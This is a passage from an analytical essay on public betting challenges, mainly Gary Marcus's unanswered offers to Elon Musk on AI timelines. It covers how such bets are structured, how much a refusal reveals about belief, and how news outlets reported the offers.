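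Naming a judge reassures the other side that the challenger won't decide the result. Without a judge, an offer can end unresolved. In 2021 David Beasley, then head of the World Food Programme, claimed that $6 billion from billionaires could help save 42 million people from starvation. Musk agreed to pay if the agency explained exactly how, with open accounts. It published an outline of a $6.6 billion plan, but nobody had the job of ruling on whether the outline met his condition, and according to Financial Express the matter fizzled out.

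Rootclaim, a company that analyses disputed questions, has a standing offer to bet $100,000 on its conclusions, with debates before judges whom both sides accept, according to an Alexander essay copied on the wiki page *Peter Miller*. Readers urged Alexander to accept the offer and bet on vitamin D and COVID-19. He and Rootclaim's founder discussed it but couldn't agree on terms, so a good procedure for choosing judges doesn't guarantee a bet.

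Offering a choice of odds stops the other person from objecting that even money doesn't match his beliefs. The challenger could publish a short list, such as even odds, three to one and ten to one, and let the other person pick. Grilo (2025), in *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$*, leaves his offer of up to $10,000 open to anyone with short timelines and invites people to suggest changes.

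Terms taken from the claimant's own words are harder to disown, but they are likely to be vague because most claims are. When Marcus offered Musk a bet in 2022, he wrote precise tests that Musk had never endorsed. His 2024 offer used Musk's own claim but included no test for it. The best way to avoid both problems is to quote the claim and then ask its author what would count as fulfilling it.

| Offer | Money in escrow | Judge | Odds | Whose words |
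|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus to Musk, 2022 | No | None named | Even | Marcus's tests |
| Marcus to Musk, 2024 | No | None named | Even | Musk's claim, without a test |
| deBoer to Alexander, 2026 | None reported | None reported; mostly official statistics | Even | deBoer's thresholds |
| Grilo's standing offer | No | Depends on the bet | Negotiable | Open to changes |
| Silver to Scarborough, 2012 | No | None needed | Even | The election result |
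| Acemoglu to Musk, 2026 | No stake | Impartial body to approve charities | None | Musk's claim and date |
| Marcus and Brundage (accepted) | None reported | Agreed panel | 10:1 | Marcus's tasks, revised together |
| *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (accepted) | Expressly none | Official data; neutral arbiter for disputes | 4:1 | Negotiated in public |

The growth bet has no escrow either. Its parties call it an "honor commitment backed by reputation", which is good enough for people who have signed a bet and agreed how to settle it. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* records the negotiation. Moll made a proposal on X on 14 August 2026, and MacAskill replied with terms the same day. The next day, Moll added a clause so that a rebound from a recession wouldn't count as explosive growth, and MacAskill added one so that official statisticians couldn't change the result by counting AI systems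 as people. Moll found a taker within two days, after letting the other side help write the terms and offering $4 for every $1.

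## What declining a bet shows about belief

Plenty of people believe things and never bet on them, which weakens the usual argument for treating an unanswered offer as proof of bad faith. The argument is that if you believed what you said, you would bet, and since you did not bet, you do not believe it. This is logically valid, but the first premise is weak.

LessWrong, whose members often bet with each other, has a norm that someone offered a bet should generally either accept it, expecting to make money, or change their beliefs until it no longer looks profitable. The norm has exceptions, such as doubt about whether the other side will pay. A refusal can therefore be evidence of what someone believes, but not proof, and it is weaker evidence the more often sincere people also refuse.

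### How far silence should move an observer

Suppose an observer thinks there is a chance *s* that a speaker is sincere, meaning that he really has the confidence his words express. Let *u* be the chance that a sincere speaker would leave the offer unaccepted, and *v* the chance that an insincere one would. Once the speaker has left it unaccepted, the observer's belief in his sincerity should be

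*su* / (*su* + (1 − *s*)*v*).

The size of the change depends on the likelihood ratio *v* / *u*, the probability that an insincere speaker stays silent divided by the probability that a sincere one does. If the two probabilities are equal, the observer learns nothing about the speaker's sincerity from silence.

Suppose, for illustration, that a celebrity who is constantly challenged to bets would ignore 90% of them if he were sincere and 99% if he were not. Ignoring a challenge is then only 1.1 times as likely if he is insincere, so an observer who started at 50% confidence in his sincerity should move to about 48%. A habitual bettor might decline 30% of offers on claims he believes and 90% on claims he doesn't. A refusal is then three times as likely if he doesn't believe the claim, and it should move the observer from 50% to 25%. Caplan has made dozens of bets, so if he refused to bet on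 one of his own predictions, his readers would have reason to question whether he believed it.

An acceptance from the celebrity would be far more informative than his silence. He accepts 10% of offers when sincere and 1% when not, so an acceptance would raise the observer's belief that he is sincere from 50% to 91%. But the challenger will most likely get silence and learn almost nothing from it.

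Starting beliefs matter as well. An observer who put the chance that the celebrity was sincere at 20% before the silence would lower it to about 18.5% afterward. Nearly all of that observer's distrust came before the silence, though the observer may feel that the silence settled the question.

Musk's silence in 2024 can be assessed without guessing *u* and *v*. Marcus agreed with a prediction market that gave Musk about a 7% chance of accepting. Suppose an observer shared that estimate and thought it 50-50 whether Musk was sincere. Silence would count most against his sincerity if he would accept only when sincere, which would make his chance of accepting when sincere 14%. Even then, silence should lower the observer's belief in his sincerity only to 46% (0.43 / 0.93), because the observer already expected Musk not to accept.

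### Why a sincere person might say no

An essay on Econlib compares betting challenges to a playground dare. Some boys dare Freddy to pull Mary's ponytail, and when he refuses they taunt him for being afraid, though he may just be polite or kind. The essayist complains that many people can't imagine any reason for refusing a bet except fear of losing money. Any other reason for refusing makes a sincere speaker more likely to decline, which pushes the likelihood ratio towards 1.

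A speaker may decline a bet because the odds require more confidence than the speaker claimed. In Bet On It's *Beating the Odds*, Caplan asks why people insist on even odds, since this usually prevents the bet. He writes that someone who is 99% sure might not want to offer 100:1 but could at least offer 5:1. Alexander's refusal of deBoer's 2029 date fits this explanation, because Alexander's published figures put the probability of AI disruption on that scale well below the 50% that the offer required.

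People may also decline a bet because the sum is too small to matter to them. A reader of Econlib (2010) told Caplan that, at Caplan's income, a $100 bet hardly differed from a $1 bet. Another replied that the difference was $99 and that professors don't earn that much. The first reader's point is much stronger for Musk, for whom even $1 million is a trivial sum, and who would have to negotiate terms with a critic to win it.

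Then there is the risk that the loser won't pay. If the speaker always pays and the opponent pays with probability *c*, the break-even probability rises from *a* / (*a* + *b*) to

*a* / (*a* + *cb*).

At even odds, a bettor needs a 50% chance of winning to break even, or about 56% if the opponent pays only 80% of the time. That difference is enough to put off somebody who is barely convinced, but not somebody who says he is certain. Private wagers are also illegal or unenforceable in many places, so a winner may have no way to collect.

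Inflation and death also complicate long bets. Caplan and Karnofsky's 20-year bet adjusts the payment for inflation, requires it within three months of a clear result, and cancels the stakes if either man dies, though the substitutes Caplan named would still declare a winner. Neither man has to lock up any money in the meantime. Someone who rejects a distant deadline without asking for terms like these probably has another reason for declining.

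### Al Gore's refusal

In June 2007 Scott Armstrong, a marketing professor at the Wharton School who specialises in forecasting, challenged former US vice president Al Gore to a ten-year bet on global temperatures. The Daily Pennsylvanian's *An inconvenient bet* (2007) reported that each man would put $10,000 in escrow and the winner would choose a charity to receive the money with interest. Armstrong would forecast no change, and he recalls in Wharton Magazine's *A friendly bet on global warming* that Gore could use any climate model's forecasts.

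Gore declined the bet after a series of emails. According to Fox News' *Al Gore would have lost global warming bet, academic says*, Armstrong quoted a spokesman as saying Gore "simply does not wish to participate in a financial wager".

The terms gave Gore other reasons to refuse. In *Climate Bet Details* (Bet On It), Caplan pointed out that Armstrong would win if 49% of the predicted warming occurred, because his forecast of no change would be slightly closer to the truth. Gore could therefore have been right that the world was warming and still lost. Caplan thought the bet was less than ideal but far from rigged. In a reply on Econlib (2007), Armstrong said the bet was about the size of the forecast errors, not their direction, and that he had needed something simple.

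Armstrong also wanted to bet against Gore in particular. Caplan praised him on Econlib (2007) for doing more than any other climate sceptic to back his views with money, but asked whether he would bet with anybody else, since many believers in climate change couldn't find a taker. Armstrong answered that there were "substantial benefits" in having Gore take the challenge, that it would encourage better science, and that Gore could surely find five minutes in the next half year. A bet with Gore would also have brought Armstrong far more attention than a bet with a stranger, which gives a famous person a reason to decline. Two less famous people did bet on climate. HuffPost's *Betting on Climate* describes how Roger Cohen, a retired oil executive, offered in 2008 to bet anyone $5,000 that the Earth would be cooler in 2017. Richard Grossman, a gynaecologist in Colorado, accepted, and Cohen later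 conceded.

Gore objected to betting as such and didn't mention the terms or the publicity. That October, Tim Ball, a climate sceptic, did the same. Ball had claimed that the world would cool over the next 20 years. When somebody challenged him to a small wager, he called the exercise "cheap, tawdry and useless" and said that he didn't bet on anything. DeSmog's *Tim Ball Balks at Climate Change Bet* (2007) accused him of running away.

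The short argument, applied to both men, implies that Gore didn't believe in warming and Ball didn't believe in cooling. A simpler explanation is that both disliked betting. Someone who never bets will decline whether he is sincere or not, so *u* and *v* are both close to 1 and his refusal shows almost nothing about his beliefs.

An insincere person can claim never to bet, but an observer can check whether they have bet on anything else, and a challenger can repeat the offer without the part they object to. Gore's spokesman objected to a "financial wager", so Gore had no stated reason to refuse a comparison of forecasts with no money involved. If Harris's story about the tequila is true, Musk couldn't truthfully claim that he never bets.

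Ten years later Armstrong announced that Gore would have lost. Moyhu (2018), a climate blog, objected that Gore had never taken part and that he had been assigned the wrong forecast. The scorers used a rise of 0.3°C over the decade and attributed it to the IPCC, the United Nations panel on climate science, which had projected about 0.2°C. On Caplan's reading of the rules, Gore would have needed about 0.15°C of warming to win with the higher forecast and about 0.1°C with the lower one. Because Gore refused the bet, Armstrong could choose the forecasts for both sides, including the one Gore would otherwise have chosen himself.

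### When the other side may know more

Armstrong had studied forecasting for five decades when he challenged Gore to a bet, so Gore might reasonably have wondered what Armstrong knew that he didn't. *Bets as forecasts, bets as probability assessment* (Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science) points out that someone's willingness to bet at given odds is itself information. It also mentions that Caplan reported winning all 23 of his bets. A person who gets an offer from someone with that record should become less confident before deciding whether to accept.

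In *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, Milgrom and Stokey (1982) consider traders who dislike risk, agree on how to interpret evidence, and have already shared their risks as well as they can, so nobody needs insurance. Each trader then learns something privately. Milgrom and Stokey prove that the traders will still not bet with each other, even though their opinions now differ, because each would take the other's agreement as evidence that the bet is a bad one.

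In one example, two people, here called Ann and Ben, consider a $1 bet at even odds. There are five possible situations, and neither can tell exactly which one they are in.

| Situation | How likely it is | Ann's chance of winning | What Ann knows | What Ben knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% | It is 1 or 2 | It is 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | It is 1 or 2 | It is 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 10% | 50% | It is 3 or 4 | It is 2 or 3 |
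| 4 | 20% | 75% | It is 3 or 4 | It is 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 25% | 20% | It is 5 | It is 4 or 5 |

Suppose Ann and Ben are in situation 3. Ann knows only that the situation is 3 or 4, which gives her a two-thirds chance of winning. Ben knows only that it is 2 or 3, which gives him a two-thirds chance too. If they consider nothing else, both will happily bet.

But Ann can think about when Ben would refuse. She would never bet in situation 5, where she knows she has a 20% chance. So when Ben knows that it is situation 4 or 5, he can work out that Ann will accept only in situation 4, where he would probably lose, and he refuses. Ann therefore knows that Ben will refuse in situation 4, and that if he accepts, it must be situation 3, where each has an even chance of winning. Ben can reason the same way. If they dislike risk even slightly, both decline, although each at first thought the bet was a good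 one. The economist Milton Harris named the result after Groucho Marx, who said he would never join a club that would have him as a member.

The theorem doesn't imply that all bets are irrational, because it applies only when both sides interpret evidence alike. Marcus and Brundage didn't meet that condition, since they had read much of the same research and disagreed about what it meant. Suspicion of the other side is a good reason for an outsider to decline a bet offered by someone at an AI laboratory, but a poor one for Musk, because he runs such a laboratory.

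### What people do in betting experiments

If people's bets depended only on their beliefs, they would have no preference between two bets they thought equally likely to win. Heath and Tversky (1991), in *Preference and Belief*, tested this with 55 students, who answered 30 general knowledge questions and rated their confidence in each answer. For half of the questions, the students then chose between betting on their answer and betting on a chip drawn from a bag, with the same chance of winning. For example, a student who was 75% sure of an answer could bet on it or on drawing one of 75 winning chips out of 100.

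The more confident students were, the more often they bet on their own answer instead of the bag. Those who took part for course credit bet on their answer 22% of the time when their confidence was 50% or less, and 69% of the time when it was 75% or more. Students who played for money showed the same pattern more weakly, at 29% and 55%. In a repeat of the experiment, the bag sometimes offered a chance of winning six percentage points higher than the student's own answer did. Even then, students who were 75% confident chose their own answer 70% of the time.

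Heath and Tversky argue that people prefer to bet on subjects where they feel competent. Experts who lose can call the result an upset, whereas novices look ignorant if they lose and lucky if they win. To separate this preference from confidence, the researchers asked 108 students to predict 12 future events, such as the winner of the Oscar for best picture. When students thought a prediction had less than a 50% chance of coming true, they preferred betting on it to an equally likely lottery 61% of the time if they knew the subject well and 36% of the time if they didn't.

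People could also lose money by preferring bets on subjects they know. In another experiment, 12 students who knew about politics and 11 who knew about football ranked bets that they considered equally likely to win. They ranked bets in their own field highest, but those would have won only 60% of the time, compared with 69% for the lottery, because the students were overconfident about what they knew.

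Prices were just as unreliable a guide to belief. Students at Stanford said what they would pay for a bet that returned $15 if more than 70% of undergraduates at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas lived on campus. The median was $3. Other students priced the opposite bet at $7. One of the two bets has to pay, so together they are worth $15, but the prices add up to $10. Dividing each price by $15 gives probabilities of 20% and 47%, which add up to 67% instead of 100%. Heath and Tversky concluded that deriving beliefs from people's choices of bets is "exceedingly difficult—if not impossible".

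The sums were small, and the students in most of the experiments were choosing between bets, not deciding whether to answer a public challenge. But a public challenge adds an audience, which should increase the fear of blame. The results fit offers to bet on something outside the other person's field. Brundage and Marcus left robots out of their bet partly because Brundage had followed robotics less closely, and deBoer asked a psychiatrist who writes about AI to bet on employment statistics. Musk, by contrast, should feel competent to bet on AI.

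Vague terms may deter people from betting even in their own field. Moore and his co-authors (2010) ran three experiments to separate dislike of ambiguity from feelings of competence, and found that each mattered independently. In one, people preferred a clear lottery to a bet on their own ability when the ambiguity came from chance rather than from doubt about their skill.

Wanting a particular result also affects whether people accept a bet. In *Betting Your Favorite to Win* (2016), Morewedge, Tang and Larrick studied whether people would bet against their own sports teams and presidential candidates so that they would get some money if their side lost. Many would not, even when the bet was free. In a talk on the experiments, *Putting All of Your Eggs in One Basket* (2015), Morewedge reported that 46% of college basketball fans about to attend a game turned down $5, or something of similar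 value, that they would receive if their team lost.

Those fans refused a free bet even though they weren't certain that their team would win. The short argument would require certainty, because a free bet has a break-even probability of zero. Optimism did not explain the refusals either. Morewedge, Tang and Larrick attribute them to loyalty, because accepting would have made the fans doubt their own commitment. The Journalist's Resource's *Most people won’t bet against favorite candidates, teams* adds that the researchers found no sign that superstition caused the refusals, and that fans were willing to bet on outcomes that would make the other team's supporters miserable. More fans accepted when the payment was larger or went to charity.

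In *Does it pay to bet on your favourite to win?*, Kossuth, Powdthavee and colleagues (2020) found similar reluctance among 94 England supporters during the 2018 World Cup. Before each of six matches, some of the supporters could keep £3 or bet it at a bookmaker's odds. Few wanted to bet on England's opponents. When England lost, happiness dropped sharply among people who had backed England but was more stable among those who had bet against them. The loyal fans had apparently misjudged what would make them feel better.

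Someone who fears an AI catastrophe may decline to bet that it will happen for the same reason that sports fans avoid betting against their own team, so declining is weak evidence of how likely they think it is. Grossman, who won his climate bet, told a newspaper, "I think we've all lost." This reluctance can't explain why a person would refuse to bet on something he hopes for. Musk was raising money to build very capable AI, so the fans' behaviour suggests that he should have been more willing than most people to bet on it.

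### Noah Smith and Bryan Caplan

An accepted bet can also mislead an observer. The economics blogger Noah Smith argued in *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* (2013) that Tabarrok's slogan about bets and bullshit was attractive but not quite true. Smith liked the idea of making economists bet on their forecasts, but he objected that people judge the risk of a bet on its own, when they should consider how it combines with everything else the bettor owns.

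Rice (2015) works through Smith's example in *Betting odds*. The economist Brad DeLong gives Smith 50-to-1 odds that inflation will go above 5%, and Smith gives Patrick Chovanec 25-to-1 odds on the same event. Smith stakes $1 against DeLong, and Chovanec stakes $1 against Smith. High inflation wins Smith $50 from DeLong and costs him $25 to Chovanec. If inflation stays low, he loses $1 and wins $1, so he can't lose overall, whatever he thinks about inflation. An observer who saw only the first bet might think he was worried about inflation, or relaxed about it if they saw only the second.

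The same reasoning can explain a refusal. An engineer whose salary and savings depend on an AI company will do badly if progress stalls. She may expect AGI within three years and still turn down a bet on it, because she would lose the bet if progress stalled, when she would also lose her job. She might even prefer to take the sceptic's side as insurance. Musk's fortune also depends partly on AI, but a million dollars is much too small a part of it for this to matter.

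In Bet On It's *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation*, Caplan sums up the view Cowen and Smith share as "portfolios reveal beliefs, bets reveal personality traits and public posturing". Cowen went further than Smith. In Marginal Revolution's *Betting your views, follow-up* (2009), he had already argued that nobody bets on more than a few of their opinions, so never betting at all is acceptable. He added that his critics had not published their own investments. He also feared that a duty to bet would become a tax on ideas. In Bet On It's *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?*, Caplan first answered that it would tax only false ideas. He then granted that it would also tax thinking out loud, but only for people who refuse to back down after constructive criticism.

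Caplan replies to the portfolio argument that if portfolios really revealed beliefs, Cowen and Smith could look at a stranger's investments and say everything the stranger believed. Nobody can do this. Owning an index fund reveals nothing about whether the owner expects AI to write a prize-worthy novel by 2027, but people can bet on exactly that. Dourado, in *Some points on betting*, reports that everybody in the dispute accepted Smith's point about hedging and Cowen's point that a large part of anyone's portfolio consists of things they can't trade.

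Caplan accepts that a single bet proves little. In Econlib's *Bets beat the market epistemically*, he gives more weight to a long record of winning, and he treats a blanket refusal to bet as a sign that people privately know they are out of their depth. His argument is reasonable because a person who objects to the odds, the deadline or the judge can suggest others, and those objections become less convincing after enough chances to do so.

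However, the argument works only if knowledgeable people usually bet. Caplan himself complained on Econlib that people who are wrong rarely agree to bet, and in the 2010 discussion a commenter, Razib, said the same about people in general. If almost everyone refuses, then *u* and *v* are both high, and a refusal is no help in telling who is knowledgeable. Caplan also claims in Bet On It's *The Silence of the Bets* that more realistic assumptions about psychology make the case for betting even stronger. The basketball fans' behavior suggests otherwise, at least for refusals, since nearly half of them turned down free money for a reason unrelated to their forecast.

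Refusing a bet is evidence that someone is less sure than he sounds, and weaker evidence that he doesn't believe the claim at all. Someone who says "definitely" but privately thinks the probability is 60% is not lying about which way he leans, but he should decline any bet that requires 90% confidence. One reader of Econlib (2016) thought this gap mattered most in politics, arguing that people too unsure to risk a tiny part of their wealth on a claim should not use it to support a policy that takes away other people's freedom. That is a good reason to expect more from people who want laws changed, but it concerns their obligations to others rather than their beliefs.

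### When declining counts against someone

Refusing a bet damages a claimant's credibility most when the challenger has removed the ordinary reasons for refusing, most importantly by using the claimant's own words and odds. Someone who says he is 90% sure of something expects to gain $800 on average from a $1,000 bet at even odds. If he refuses even though the terms match what he said, a neutral judge will rule and the money is in escrow, he is giving up that expected $800 to avoid something, and an observer can fairly ask what it is. Someone who claimed only 50% gives up nothing on average by refusing the same bet, so his refusal needs no explanation.

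Declining a bet also counts against a speaker if he gives no reason and proposes no other terms. A counter-offer is evidence of his sincerity only if he would lose money by being wrong. Alexander answered deBoer by proposing a date on which he could lose. Scarborough proposed to Silver that both donate whatever the result, so his donation didn't depend on whether he was right about the race.

Repeated refusals can add up as evidence of insincerity, but more slowly than they seem to. If the celebrity who ignores 90% of offers when sincere and 99% when insincere decided on each offer independently, ten silences would lower an observer's probability that he is sincere from 50% to about 28%. But his decisions probably aren't independent. Suppose instead that 80% of sincere celebrities never answer a challenge and the other 20% accept half of them, while 98% of insincere celebrities never answer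 and the other 2% accept half. The chance of ignoring a single offer is still 90% or 99%, but ten silences now lower the observer's probability only to about 45%, because the observer mostly learns that this celebrity doesn't answer challenges.

To learn more from repeated silence, a challenger has to change something each time, by improving the odds, naming a judge, sending the money to charity or having somebody else make the offer. Marcus offered Musk even odds every time and never named a judge, so Musk's later silences add little to the first.

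## How news reports used the offers

Marcus's unanswered offers could change what the public thought of Musk's forecasts only if journalists mentioned them. Seventeen articles about Musk's claims give a rough idea of how often they did, though this is a small sample rather than a survey. The figures are minimums, and a text that several outlets printed counts once.

| Musk's claim | Articles | Mention an offer | Cite a named expert who disagrees | Mention his earlier dates |
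|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2029 (May 2022) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| AI smarter than any human around the end of 2025 (April 2024) | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| AI superhuman at anything digital, or in all fields, by 2027 or 2028 (August and September 2026) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The singularity or superintelligence has arrived (August to November 2026) | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The table's 2022 row is poor evidence of how most outlets covered Musk's post, because a search for the offer finds only articles that mention it. The offer and expert columns also overlap, since any report of Marcus's offer also reports that he disagrees with Musk.

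In 2024, two of the six articles had little or no chance to mention the offer, which Marcus made on Tuesday 9 April, the day after Musk's interview. Slashdot's *Musk Predicts AI Will Overtake Human Intelligence Next Year* appeared on the Monday, and Morris published in Fortune at 10:39 on Tuesday morning, New York time.

### A way into the story

VentureBeat's reporter wrote in 2022 that readers should take Musk's tweets "with truckloads of salt", but covered his post because his comments "could not simply be ignored". Marcus's bet offer gave the reporter a way to cover the post without just repeating it. The article quoted Musk once, and most of its other quotations came from Marcus.

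Marcus used the space to raise concerns the bet would not have covered, since they could all be true even if AI passed every one of his tests by 2029. He complained that investors were putting money into the wrong things, and that the image generator DALL-E 2 and the language model GPT-3 would probably create an "avalanche of misinformation". He thought businesses and policymakers were treating AI as magic.

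His argument also appeared abroad alongside the offer. TechLife published a machine-translated Chinese report that repeated his reasons for doubting the 2029 date, one of them under the heading "Musk is a 'big talk' prophet". The report also said that Musk had not replied.

The challengers, Wadhwa and Marcus, wrote the coverage in Fortune themselves. Fortune labelled their article as commentary and added that the opinions were solely theirs, so it was clear who was speaking. Other sites then reprinted it. India Currents changed "This week" to "Last month" in the sentence about Musk's post. An insurance site retitled the piece *Elon Musk Is Wrong About AI*, removed the word "Tuesday" from the account of how the offer began, and changed "Just a few weeks ago" to "Recently". That site's readers would have found it harder to judge how long Musk had been silent, and anyone who saw all three versions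 might have thought they were three separate opinions.

Three days after Marcus's letter, The Next Web published an article about Musk's silence. Its writer called Musk "Chicken Executive Officer" and doubted that any serious person working in AI, apart from investors, shared his belief. Less than two weeks later, Alexander pointed out that Metaculus forecasts favoured Musk's side of the offer. Forecasters do not have to work in AI, so this does not refute The Next Web, but a writer who had checked the odds would have found it harder to present Musk's claim as a joke.

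### April 2024: a critic or a track record

Morris compared Musk's new forecast with his missed dates for self-driving cars, Mars and the Cybertruck, which showed readers that Musk is often too early. But Morris quoted no critics, so readers didn't learn why AI in particular might take longer, which Marcus could have explained. Slashdot shared a news report that also compared the forecast with Musk's earlier ones.

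PYMNTS's *Elon Musk Predicts AI Will Surpass Human Intelligence by 2026, Sparking Debate* described a "vigorous debate" among experts, but the main person it quoted on the date, Yigit Ihlamur, supported Musk. Ihlamur, an AI researcher who founded an investment firm, said "Elon is right," but added that AI would be smarter than people in more areas, "but not all areas". On Marcus's reading of the forecast, Musk would lose if the best humans were still better at even one intellectual task, so on those terms Ihlamur was predicting that Musk would lose. A reporter who knew about the offer could have asked Ihlamur which side of the bet he would take. PYMNTS also spoke to Abdullah Ahmed, who runs a data company, but he was worried about misinformation and did not dispute the date.

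The offers got Marcus an interview with Business Insider. He said there that he badly wanted a public discussion with Musk about the real state of AI, according to the Argentine newspaper El Cronista. He had told VentureBeat much the same two years earlier. The $10 million made a good headline, and through the coverage Spanish-speaking readers also learned that he wanted a debate.

Gizmodo mentioned the $1 million offer in a list of Musk's worst predictions and broken promises, which Quartz also ran. It used the offer to show that people who know AI disagreed with him. It also noted that technical problems had cut short the conversation on his own platform in which he made the forecast. But the forecast had not failed yet, and Gizmodo acknowledged that everyone would have to wait and see, which is a reason to leave a prediction off such a list until its date has passed.

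### Mistakes about sums, people and words

The web address of one El Cronista article gives Hankejh's stake as "10000 millones" ($10 billion), a thousand times the correct figure of $10 million. The address probably preserves the original headline. The article itself gives the correct figure, as does the newspaper's other article, which credits Business Insider, so the mistake probably began with a headline writer at El Cronista. A stake of $10 billion would have been more than half the $18 billion valuation that Musk was seeking for xAI.

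Marcus offered the bet to Musk alone, and each man would have risked $1 million. The same article wrongly reports that Marcus promised $1 million to anyone in the scientific community who could refute his predictions. That would have been a prize, with only Marcus's money at risk.

Gizmodo and Quartz called Marcus the chief executive of Geometric Intelligence, and El Cronista wrote that he leads a start-up that Uber bought in 2016. He founded and ran that company, but the sale came eight years before these reports. The error makes an academic critic sound like a rival executive, though it doesn't affect the offer.

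Errors in quoting Musk matter more, because anyone who wants to bet on a forecast needs its exact words. In August 2026, Raj quoted him as writing "anything digital that humans can". In the post, which Raj reproduces further down, Musk wrote "anything digital" and "at a superhuman level". An AI that only matched people would satisfy Raj's wording but not Musk's. Free Press Journal attributed a list of fields to Musk, including coding, legal work and design, but he named none in the post.

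Three weeks later, news reports gave two versions of Musk's next forecast on the same day. Mehta reported that AI could outperform people in all fields by the end of 2027 or 2028. The headline of Jin (2026), in *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года*, included "2028 at the latest", which sounds like a guarantee. In November, El Cronista quoted Musk in English as writing "Accept new mind-blowing feat achieved by superintelligence", which reads as if it had been translated into Spanish and back.

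### The forecast on its own

None of the four 2026 articles about Musk's new deadlines named a date he had already missed. Raj had room to name one, since he wrote several paragraphs about the hacking incidents that had prompted the exchange. NDTV Profit's *Elon Musk's Bold Timeline* (2026) noted that Musk had "repeatedly made bullish predictions" and called the new one "a forecast rather than an established technological milestone", a description that fits every forecast and so didn't help readers judge this one.

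NDTV Profit also quoted Chen Deli, a senior researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, who thought AI could take over people's remaining work in the next 10 to 20 years. Although Chen was talking about jobs and Musk about ability, Chen's timetable is far slower than Musk's "the end of next year", and the article didn't compare the two. Mehta did include the objection that a growing role in research need not mean mastery of every discipline, but attributed it only to "experts".

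On 1 September Musk spoke by video to the G20 summit in Asheville, North Carolina. The next day Sina's *马斯克：明年底AI通吃数字领域工作 人类将无法与AI竞争软件开发* (2026) carried his forecast to Chinese readers in its headline, which said that AI would take over digital work by the end of the next year and that people could not compete with it at writing software.

A reporter could check Musk's prediction against his earlier ones without using Marcus's offer. In April 2024 Musk expected AI to exceed all humans combined in about five years, which meant 2029. On a podcast in 2025 he said 2030. In July 2026 he gave a long interview to Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist. Advanced Television's *Musk* (2026) put the same prediction first in its list, again with a date five years away, which now meant 2031, so the date had moved later by the 27 months that had passed since April 2024.

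Fong's *Musk highlights existential threat amid headlong race for AI* repeated Musk's five-year timetable and described him as "known for provocative forecasts". *Najodważniejsza prognoza Muska*, in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, called his timetable far more radical than the one most of the AI industry had given two or three years earlier. It did not compare it with the timetable Musk himself had given then, which was more radical.

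Reporters scrutinized Musk's claims that the singularity or superintelligence had already arrived much more than they scrutinized forecasts. Live Science wrote to Crowcroft at Cambridge. El Cronista reported LeCun's objection, which he had posted as a reply to Musk. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* collected doubts from several people, including two University of Sydney professors who rejected the idea that humans and machines are climbing a "single ladder". This may be because experts can already judge whether a machine has arrived but can't yet check a forecast for next year, though three articles are too few to be sure.

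The Week also quoted Marcus, who had written in his newsletter that Altman was "simply aping Elon". By then Marcus could get into the news without offering a bet. When Musk predicted in Riyadh that humanoid robots would probably outnumber people by 2040, the news site Decrypt asked Marcus for comment, and he cited Musk's "track record of overoptimistic predictions". Fortune, which had printed the 2022 challenge, published several more of his commentaries between January 2025 and April 2026.

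### Marcus's complaint about technology journalism

On 2 September 2026 Marcus wrote that journalists very rarely call Musk out for moving his dates. He thought most simply print what a chief executive says, as they had done for a decade with driverless cars. His example was that morning's email from The Information, a technology business publication, which reported Musk's predictions of a billion humanoid robots and a fivefold gain in productivity. Marcus granted that the email explained why Musk wants to build the robots, but he thought The Information should also have looked at Musk's record and asked why his errors always seem to favour his companies' share prices. He added that political reporters do this kind of checking all the time.

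Marcus had made a similar complaint in February about the Financial Times, which had printed Suleyman's promises about white-collar work. He asked for more context about conflicts of interest and past predictions, and for more outside opinions. He suspected that editors like stories about imminent, sweeping change because readers click on them.

The four articles on Musk's 2026 deadlines fit this complaint well, but they are a small and narrow sample. All four come from the websites of Indian outlets, and none from the newspapers Marcus usually criticises.

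Other journalists have done what he asks. The Autopian's *Elon Musk Predicts Level 4 Or 5 Full Self-Driving ‘Later This Year’* (2023), on a site for car enthusiasts, counted ten years in a row in which Musk had promised full self-driving for that year or the next. RTVI's *«А как быть с дефицитом ресурсов?»*, a Russian-language report on the Economist interview, put Musk's claims to two experts. Both objected that nobody can measure the total intelligence of humanity. One of them, the security consultant Alexey Lukatsky, proposed the more careful claim that AI systems of the early 2030s may well beat almost any individual at a very wide range of intellectual tasks. Lukatsky had no money at stake, but a person drafting a bet also has to replace a grand phrase with something closer to a test.

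He also questioned Musk's estimate that AI has a 10 to 20% chance of wiping out humanity. He pointed out that no statistical model produced that figure, because there is no record of how many earlier civilisations built AGI and then died out.

Marcus himself named two exceptions, the editor Minton Beddoes and Ronan Farrow, who had challenged Altman in The New Yorker. Advanced Television reported that Minton Beddoes pressed Musk on how the economy would change and got few specifics. Alvy (2026), in *Las predicciones de Elon Musk, el moderno «Casandra», para el futuro cercano*, found the interview slightly hostile. By his account, she disputed Musk's premises several times, until Musk criticized the media and insisted that he was very good at predicting the future. Musk had not defended his forecasting in response to the two offers of a million dollars.

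One of Marcus's examples is weaker than he thinks. Altman told TIME that a year earlier he had not expected superintelligence in the short term. Marcus objected that thirteen months earlier Altman had said GPT-5 could do anything a person with a PhD could, and that the interviewer had not bothered to look this up. But someone can believe that a model matches a person with a PhD and still not expect superintelligence soon, so a journalist could not use the two statements to show that Altman had changed his story.

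deBoer shares the general complaint. He wrote in February 2026 that opinion in outlets with mass audiences was "overwhelmingly credulous", and that he could not understand why people kept describing the media as full of AI sceptics. Evidently some commentators see the opposite bias, though he argued with them only in general terms. No reply to Marcus from The Information, or from a scholar of journalism, seems to have appeared.

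A prediction by the world's richest man is news in itself, which is a fair reason to report it. Having to write a short item within hours is a less convincing reason to leave out his earlier forecasts, because Morris fitted three missed dates into one paragraph the morning after the interview.

### Holding Musk to 2025

Musk's 2024 forecast failed at the end of 2025, and a reporter could then have covered it together with the unanswered offer. On 13 January, Fortune (2026) reported four new predictions by Musk, including that Optimus robots that are great surgeons would probably outnumber human surgeons by 2030. The missed targets it mentioned were production targets for the robots, not his 2024 forecast.

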